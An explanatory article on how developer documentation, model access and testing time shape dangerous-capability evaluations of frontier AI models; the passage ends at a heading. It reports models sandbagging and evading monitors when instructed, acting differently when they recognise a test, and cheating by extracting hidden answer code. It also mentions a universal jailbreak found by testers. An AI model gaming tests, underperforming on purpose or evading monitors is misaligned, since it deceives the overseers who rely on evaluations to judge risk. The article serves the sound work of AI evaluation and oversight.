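# Model documentation as an input to dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI

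## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and which documents surround them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a defended computer network or carrying out AI research without human researchers. Companies that develop the most advanced models, known as frontier models, run these tests, as do private organisations and government institutes. Model documentation is any written account of how a developer made, configured, tested or protected a model, whether published or shared in confidence. Evaluators need it because a score applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions, and they cannot identify either from the score alone.

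Model documentation is older than dangerous-capability evaluations. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was much longer and covered dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals, which later became the research organisation METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could spread and sustain itself without human help, and other testers had tested it on hacking and on buying chemical compounds. Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) cited these tests as early work and proposed that developers build such testing into their decisions about training, release and security. It also proposed that developers show outsiders a risk assessment before release,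 with the test results and the developer's reasons for thinking the release safe.

### What the tests measure

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it is inclined to do. Their working rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous abilities, including deception and political strategy. Developers' safety policies today give the most weight to tests concerning biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and autonomy, which includes AI research.

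Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

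Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows that a high score does not by itself settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold. The model scored 0.59 on virology questions that include images, where human experts averaged 0.22. It scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two long tasks about planning how to acquire a pathogen, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic still judged that Opus 5 stayed below the higher threshold, based partly on evidence from outside the standard tests. It gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project that called for 30 designs. Mythos 5, another Claude model, delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are thin evidence, but they suggest that a model can score high on bounded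 tasks and still do poorly on a long, open one.

Cyber tests are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, so that software can score the attempt automatically. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an undated account from before February 2025, recommends covering many kinds of cyber task because the institute's results varied greatly between them. Opus 5's results were also uneven. It was better than its predecessor at finding software flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the company's first "Critical" cyber rating, which means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

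Evaluators test autonomy and AI research ability with long software and research tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. METR did not have enough hard tasks ready to put an upper limit on the model's ability. It still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement on the model's mistakes in open-ended work, the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

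Anthropic's own case on AI research relies even less on test scores. It argued that Opus 5 was below its threshold because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Both are facts about work inside Anthropic, so an outsider can learn them only from the company or through access to its staff and records.

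### Who runs the tests, and when

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought this testing was irreplaceable because a developer's staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders. But a developer also has an interest in releasing its product, so the AI Security Institute argued for external evaluators, who test a model or review evidence about it from outside the company. The institute said they can choose which risks to examine and check a company's claims without a stake in the result. A government institute can also bring in national-security knowledge that a company lacks. The AI Security Institute did not think the science was mature enough for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

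Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to begin testing before a model exists by examining smaller or earlier models for warning signs, then to test at intervals during training and again before release. They also suggested that internal use could require its own test, since staff may use a model long before customers do. After release, the AI Security Institute would repeat tests when the developer adds tools such as web search or trains the model further for a special field. Discoveries elsewhere can also make an old result obsolete, even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-3 had been available for many months when researchers showed that it performed much better on some problems when prompted to reason in steps.

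Outside evaluators usually have little time. The AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for a light, automated round of tests, including checks and reporting. It allowed several weeks for the deepest kind, which brings in experts and may compare people using AI with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR (2026) recorded its observations of the next version, Mythos 5.2, on September 23, from an early version of the model, and Anthropic released the model on November 9.

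### Why a low score needs supporting information

A model can score low because it lacks an ability or because the test failed to bring the ability out. Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give on a task. The AI Security Institute's methods include better prompts, different settings, extra training on similar tasks and a stronger harness. A harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model works, and a good one lets the model run programs, search files and recover from errors. The result also depends on which checkpoint is tested. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at a particular point in training, and further training can change what the model can do.

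Safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training, filters and monitors, can hide the ability an evaluator is testing for. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered the results of several biology tests, so the company took some scores from an earlier helpful-only version, meaning one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused. Product names don't reliably show which safeguards were in place during a test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as one underlying model with different safeguards, so they could get different scores on the same biology test.

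A model may itself cause a low score by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could underperform on evaluations without detection. Monitors that detect no sandbagging therefore cannot rule it out, although the finding is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being instructed to.

All these causes can produce a false negative, a test result that misses a dangerous capability. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that evaluators put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20% before the test, and that a harmless model always scores low. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless.

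- **Good elicitation:** a dangerous model scores low 10% of the time. The low scorers are then 20 dangerous models and 800 harmless ones, so the chance of danger after a low score is 20 ÷ 820, or about 2.4%.
- **Poor elicitation:** a dangerous model scores low 50% of the time. The low scorers are then 100 dangerous models and 800 harmless ones, and the chance is 100 ÷ 900, or about 11%.

In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test and *m* is the share of dangerous models that the test misses, the chance after a low score is *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*). If the test misses every dangerous model, *m* is 1 and the chance stays at 20%, so the evaluator has learned nothing. The score sheet looks the same whatever *m* is, so to estimate *m*, an evaluator has to know which checkpoint was tested, whether it refused, what tools it had and how hard anyone tried to improve its performance.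 Even then the estimate is rough, because it depends on how much of a system's full ability such tests can bring out, which the AI Security Institute regarded as an open scientific question.

High scores can also mislead. If evaluators tune their prompts and harness on the same tasks they later use for the test, the result will overstate the model's ability, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Test questions that appear in a model's training data can have a similar effect.

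### The documents and their readers

A model report, also called a model card or system card, is a public document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Anthropic publishes one with each release and issues risk reports, which cover all its models together, on a separate schedule. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, covers the company's models and actions as of July 15, and the public version has redactions. Developers may revise a model report after publishing it. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in its first month, once to correct health-test scores from a faulty setup. Anyone who relies on a figure from a model report should therefore note the version's date.

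Developers may give external evaluators more information in confidence than they publish. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers.

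Regulators receive documents under legal or voluntary regimes. Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a confidential safety report, the EU Model Report, to the European AI Office. California has its own transparency law for frontier developers.

Documents also differ in whether they are inputs to an evaluation or outputs of one. The questionnaire answers on Mythos 5.1 were an input that helped METR judge the model. The summary METR wrote afterwards was an output, which Anthropic could edit and which appeared in the model's system card with METR's approval. An output of one evaluation can also become an input to another. METR published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 and used its findings as background when it assessed Mythos 5.1 that summer. Anthropic's August risk report, which draws on the company's own evaluations, was the only evidence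 for an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

This reuse affects how much confidence a reader can place in a published conclusion. METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this judgment mainly on one test, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. If Anthropic's text states the same view, the two documents together are stronger evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but weaker evidence than two independent measurements.

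## What information evaluators need and what they receive

An outside evaluator depends on the developer for a way to run the model, facts about the model, and enough time to use both. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat these three separately because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. They wrote the paper partly because of a gap in the EU Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code largely leaves "appropriate" undefined, apart from a figure of 20 business days for most tests.

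### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its responses. Charnock and colleagues also include access to earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the option to switch off safety filters, and raw reasoning traces (the unedited text a model produces as it works through a problem before answering). Evaluators who have only the public product get none of these, and query limits may prevent them from making enough attempts for a reliable score.

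Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and some ability to change the model. Evaluators may be able to fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. They may also see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word.

Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives the correct letter in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3. If an evaluator can only collect answers, 100 of them give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 0.046, so the estimate could easily be 0.25 or 0.35. An evaluator who sees log-probabilities can get the 0.3 from a single query. The saving is smaller if the model reasons at length before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, and the evaluator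 still has to sample many chains of reasoning.

With white-box access, an evaluator can see and alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and can see gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output. The evaluator can then look for internal signs that the model recognises a test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. The developer can provide this access without handing over the model, either through an application programming interface (API) to its own servers or by having evaluators work at its offices.

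### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public facts an evaluator might want into four kinds and grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. The table gives examples. "Dual-use" material has both harmless and dangerous applications. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
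|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and websites left out; dual-use topics included | Share of the data that is dual-use; estimate of how much got past the filters | Detailed breakdown of the data; how the developer selected and filtered it |
| Deployment configuration | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings; settings that control how the model picks words | Design of the harness, including filters on outside sources |
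| Internal evaluations | Yes-or-no statements about the developer's own results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports; transcripts of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards; types of incident the developer tracks | Design and error rates of filters and monitors | Direct access to the filters; data used for refusal training |

Facts about training data suggest what a model may have learned, and therefore which capabilities to test. The deployment configuration helps explain failures. For example, if a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, the system prompt may show that the developer told it to refuse. Details of the safeguards let evaluators target likely weak points instead of spending time guessing.

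The differences between the three grades are clearest for internal evaluations. OpenAI once gave METR a yes-or-no statement that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. Such a statement protects against METR missing an ability that OpenAI has already seen, but not against both missing it. With OpenAI's methods and sample sizes, METR could have judged how thoroughly OpenAI had tested the model. With the transcripts, it could also have checked whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly designed.

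Some conclusions about a model depend on what the developer tells the evaluator. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 OpenAI model, METR concluded that the model involved no risk-critical changes to architecture or training incentives. An evaluator cannot establish either fact by prompting the model, so such a conclusion requires developer assurances, meaning the developer's statements about facts the evaluator cannot observe.

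### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) consists of black-box access, mostly minimal information and at least 20 business days. They think AL1 could suit a minor update to an existing model, or a new model that poses little systemic risk, because it allows evaluators to give only basic assurance.

Access Level 2 (AL2) adds grey-box access, more of the deployment settings and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own evaluations, but keeps the same minimum time. The authors recommend AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and consider it "clearly within reach" for developers today. Access Level 3 (AL3) adds white-box access, full internal reports, a breakdown of the training data and more than 20 business days. It could suit a model whose abilities have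 increased sharply, especially if the release decision depends on the result of the external evaluation.

The paper matches these levels to three standards in the EU Code. AL1 corresponds to "best practice", meaning the methods that developers generally accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. AL2 corresponds to "the state of the art", meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology. AL3 corresponds to "more innovative" processes, which go beyond the state of the art. A company that meets one of the first two standards does not necessarily comply with the Code.

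The match is the authors' judgement, based on published evaluation reports, earlier research, conversations with experts and their interpretation of the Code. They acknowledge that others could interpret the Code differently and that developers may give evaluators more than the public record shows. Nobody gave the same model to teams at AL1, AL2 and AL3 and counted how many dangerous capabilities each team missed, so the size of the benefit from moving up a level is unknown.

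The labels are also less precise than they seem. The paper describes AL1 as "minimal information", but AL1 includes the design and performance of safety filters, which the paper grades as substantial elsewhere. The authors included these because the Code requires evaluators to assess whether safeguards work. AL2, described as "substantial information", adds nothing to AL1 on training data, because no developer appeared to have disclosed more. For training data, the "state of the art" therefore reflects what developers have been willing to share, which may be less than evaluators need. Evaluators will give readers more information if they list the items they received instead of reporting only a level.

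### How time limits the use of access and information

More information is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to act on it. Suppose a team has five working days and receives hundreds of transcripts from the developer's own tests. Reading them might suggest a better test, but the team would still have to build it, fix its faults and run it enough times to trust the result, so it will probably run the tests it already has. Charnock and colleagues think that having three weeks or less usually rules out new methods, custom harnesses and repeats of failed tests.

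Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

Better access can partly make up for a lack of time. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples needed, as in the multiple-choice example, and good documentation helps a team interpret its results sooner. A developer that doesn't want to reveal much about how it built a model could instead offer deeper access to the model itself. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can fully replace another. For example, an evaluator who has the whole training dataset but can only prompt the model may still find it very hard to detect a backdoor,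 a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently.

Long testing periods also have a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model during the 20 days and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

### How much time evaluators have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is more a guide than an authoritative record. It also omits the many evaluations whose length nobody published. The table shows a selection from the list, plus METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is taken from Anthropic's system card.

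| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
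| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

None of these periods reaches 20 business days, although METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release. The periods also don't lengthen steadily, as the UK institute had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, which was released less than three months earlier. Under the 20-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues took from the Code, most evaluations on the public record gave evaluators too little time to qualify as AL1.

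Time was still a constraint in September 2026, when the UK institute tested how easily a monitor could follow the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that limited testing time reduced the depth of the institute's analysis. The institute therefore reported only that the model had abilities that might help it evade a monitor, and made no claim about how well monitoring of Astra works overall.

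### Which gaps have narrowed

Evaluators now receive more information than they did in 2025, at least in the best-documented cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that evaluators of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, selected internal results and versions with fewer safeguards, and that some organisations could also read the raw reasoning traces. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recorded that the deepest access OpenAI had given its listed evaluators was to a helpful-only or base model. A base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

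In June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, with raw reasoning traces (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding harness, scores on other benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and information about incidents inside the company. The harness guide helps an outside team avoid a low score caused by a poor setup. The incident information gave METR evidence of how the model behaved in OpenAI's daily work, which METR could not have observed itself.

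METR needed this extra information because its main test did not give a reliable result. The test estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

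METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far more capable than other leading models. This conclusion depended on measurements that OpenAI had made and chosen to share. Without them, METR would have had to rely mainly on the trend.

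METR's work on Mythos 5.1 also relied more on information than on its own tests, according to METR's statement in Anthropic's system card. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, METR had black-box access and half the time that AL1 requires, but it received much more than yes-or-no statements about internal results.

METR still lacked basic information about training. Mythos 5.1 did particularly well in the model-training contest that METR later used for Mythos 5.2, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model for similar tasks. If so, the result would be weaker evidence of the model's general research ability. A list of the subjects covered in fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues grade as minimal disclosure, might have helped METR determine whether this had happened.

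Biology evaluators have had a good choice of model versions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received two versions of GPT-6 Astra for testing its abilities, one of them helpful-only, and two more with safeguards. It could therefore test what the model could do separately from what the safeguards would stop. Access to activations or gradients is much rarer. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and none of the outside tests described above used such methods.

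### The case for going beyond black-box access

In 2024, before these models existed, Stephen Casper, who later co-wrote the Charnock paper, and other colleagues argued that black-box access, which allows only prompting, was insufficient for rigorous audits. An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's techniques. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Later research found that evaluators who could alter a model's internal state uncovered harmful behaviour that prompts had missed. That research used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it is less certain how much the same methods would add on leading closed models.

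Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds a newer reason for deeper access, evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. Apollo and OpenAI had studied its effect on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by editing the model's reasoning traces, and found that the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts could not have run this experiment.

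Evaluators also need more than the traces, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also wants them to have the controls that some developers already use to suppress evaluation awareness in their own tests.

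These experiments mostly examine how a model chooses to behave, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it can do. They are relevant to capability tests mainly because a model may be able to sandbag without revealing it in its reasoning trace. The risk is greater with recent models. When the UK institute told Astra to keep its reasoning within certain constraints, the model complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raw reasoning was becoming less reliable as evidence while evaluators were gaining wider access to it.

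Apollo tests models for developers and would itself benefit from the access it recommends, but one of its proposals avoids much of the argument about access levels. If a developer's internal evaluation relied on a certain kind of access, external evaluators would receive something equivalent unless the developer could show that they didn't need it. The rule would have an immediate effect because Anthropic and OpenAI already use deeper access than they usually give outsiders.

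### Why developers give less

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators the information and models that it intends to make public or put into production. It provides helpful-only models or confidential information when a particular evaluation requires them. Its main stated reason for limiting access is security, since deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. Charnock and colleagues add that staff have to set up and supervise deeper access, and that a longer test may delay a release.

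Some tests are also too demanding for most outside organisations to run. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure and expertise to repeat this, so OpenAI instead spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and records of the test runs, and asked for recommendations. It changed the fine-tuning process on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions. This is a reasonable use of documentation where independent testing is impractical, but the reviewers had no measurements of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

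Governments can limit access as well. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the UK institute the model before release, although similar US organisations had received it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government could review frontier models. By contrast, OpenAI's card for Astra, published the same month, includes results from the UK institute.

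*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. On October 12 the UK government announced that its institute would keep its early access. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

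## Which system is tested and how its full ability is drawn out

An evaluator with early access to a model still has to find out exactly which system it received. A name such as "GPT-5.5" can cover several checkpoints, and each can run with different settings, instructions, tools and safeguards. A configuration record lists all of these, so readers can tell which system produced a score and judge whether the score applies to the system they are worried about.

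### What a model's name leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI later received a newer checkpoint under the same name, which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Someone who had read only the first result would have thought that Mythos Preview could not complete the range.

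The model behind a name can also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports comparison scores from the latest versions of the company's older models, so its GPT-5.4 may differ slightly from the GPT-5.4 that OpenAI tested at launch. If two cards give different scores for GPT-5.4, a reader could attribute the difference to chance when the model itself has changed.

The reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at several settings with the same harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. A report that gave only the first figure would make Astra look far less capable than it is. But more reasoning doesn't always help. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off,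 twice its score at the low setting.

The same problem arises in biology. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses extra parallel computation. OpenAI tested both on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% once OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it, at 81.67%. An evaluator who tested only the standard setting could wrongly conclude that the underlying model cannot reach the expert baseline.

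System prompts can make a capable model look incapable. If a system prompt tells a model to decline all questions about viruses, an evaluator who doesn't know this may score the refusals as ignorance, although anyone who can change the system prompt may get the answers. Instructions to ask for confirmation can have a similar effect. In its own products, OpenAI uses the system message to tell the model when it must ask the user to confirm a risky action on a computer. In an automated test with no user to reply, the model might stop there, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that it can't do the task.

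Tools affect how far a result applies. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications, without showing it the applications' source code. A reader who didn't know this might take the score as the limit of what GPT-5.5 can do against open-source software, whose code any attacker can read. Tools can make a model look better than it is on its own. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, the model built maze solvers and other software for particular games. ARC Prize therefore treats those scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

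Saying that safeguards were "off" may not be specific enough. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but the model could still refuse requests itself. In one set of multi-step biology tasks, it refused often enough to limit SecureBio's analysis. Readers who knew only that the filters were off could mistake those refusals for inability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI received a second checkpoint that refused less. CAISI's cyber experts used it when the launch version refused to continue.

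To limit the uncertainty from refusals in its test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports both the original score and a second score that counts every refusal or incomplete safe answer as a success. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 15, its score without refusals would be between 60% and 75%. The refusals could then change the conclusion if the level of concern is 70%, but not if it is 80%. The method is less useful for long tasks, because a refusal near the start leaves almost no evidence of how the model would have handled the remaining steps.

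Readers need to know when the evaluator used a helpful-only version, which avoids most refusals. Otherwise they may overestimate what an ordinary customer can get from the released product. If the evaluator tested only the protected version, readers may underestimate what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. The AI Security Institute considers it essential to have both versions. The record should also identify the checkpoint behind the helpful-only version. If it is an earlier one, as with Mythos 5.1, a low score could reflect unfinished training.

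### What a configuration record contains

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget. The budget can include turns, attempts, time, cost and tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The playbook allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. It doesn't separately ask for a checkpoint identifier, although the two results for Mythos Preview show why one is necessary.

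ARC Prize already keeps records of this kind. Under its testing policy, it creates a configuration file for each model that lists the model's name, reasoning level and token limits, and it declares any extra tools. For ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes replays that show each move a model made.

GPT-5.5's results on another AISI range, The Last Ones, show why such records matter. This range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. The difference could be due to a different checkpoint, a change in the set-up or chance, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

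### Testing one version and releasing another

Even a complete record describes only the version that the evaluator tested. SecureBio finished testing two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 two weeks before OpenAI released the model. Both differed slightly from the released version, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version and report any differences. CAISI and AISI tested a checkpoint that OpenAI describes as "representative" of the launch model, but that description does not specify how much the model changed afterwards.

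The model tested before release can differ from the one released. ARC Prize tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before release, and it scored 75.7% on an earlier set of puzzles. According to an update to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the released o3 was a different version, so ARC Prize had to test it separately.

Safeguards may also change after a test. In six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other outside testing campaigns. A reader told only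 that AISI tested the safeguards and OpenAI then improved them might assume that AISI had confirmed the improvement.

Because testing periods are short, the AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier than the final version and sufficiently similar to it. Evaluators would have more time to build good tests, and could use the last days before release to check whether the results still applied. But the institute considers how to define "sufficiently similar" and how best to validate results from a proxy to be open scientific questions.

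Evaluators can compare the proxy with the final model by running some of the same tasks on both with the same settings. But hard tasks are expensive, so evaluators may make only a few attempts, and they could then easily infer a difference that doesn't exist or dismiss a real one. Suppose the proxy completes a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts and the final model completes it in 6 of 10. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would still appear by chance in about 26% of such comparisons.

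Similarity on one set of tasks also doesn't guarantee similarity on another. AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even though they do better overall. A dangerous ability in a proxy is therefore a good reason to look for it in the final model, but its absence from the proxy is weaker evidence that the final model lacks it. Training after the proxy's checkpoint could add the ability, and a short comparison on other tasks might not reveal it.

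### What the developer knows about eliciting ability

An evaluator needs to know how to get the best from a model, as well as which model is under test. The developer usually knows more about this, because its staff trained the model to work in a particular way and have spent months using it. The developer can pass on that knowledge through elicitation guidance, which can cover which harness suits the model, how to handle a long working history, when to retry a failed action and how large a budget the model can use productively.

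A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how much these choices can matter. ARC Prize's standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the thinking behind them. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI had trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning available, and OpenAI's products replace an overlong history with a summary, a technique called compaction.

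When OpenAI changed both settings and reran the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official score understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% with the standard harness to 99.9% with one that retained reasoning and used compaction. These puzzle games don't test dangerous ability, but long cyberattacks also require a model to remember what it has tried.

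OpenAI reports in its playbook that compaction improved GPT-5.5's performance on the company's own cyber ranges, but the GPT-5.5 system card doesn't mention compaction. According to the card, the model passed 14 of 15 range scenarios, where a pass required only one success in 16 trials. Someone who tried to repeat the test using the card alone could leave out compaction, get a lower score and not know why.

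### How guidance reaches an evaluator

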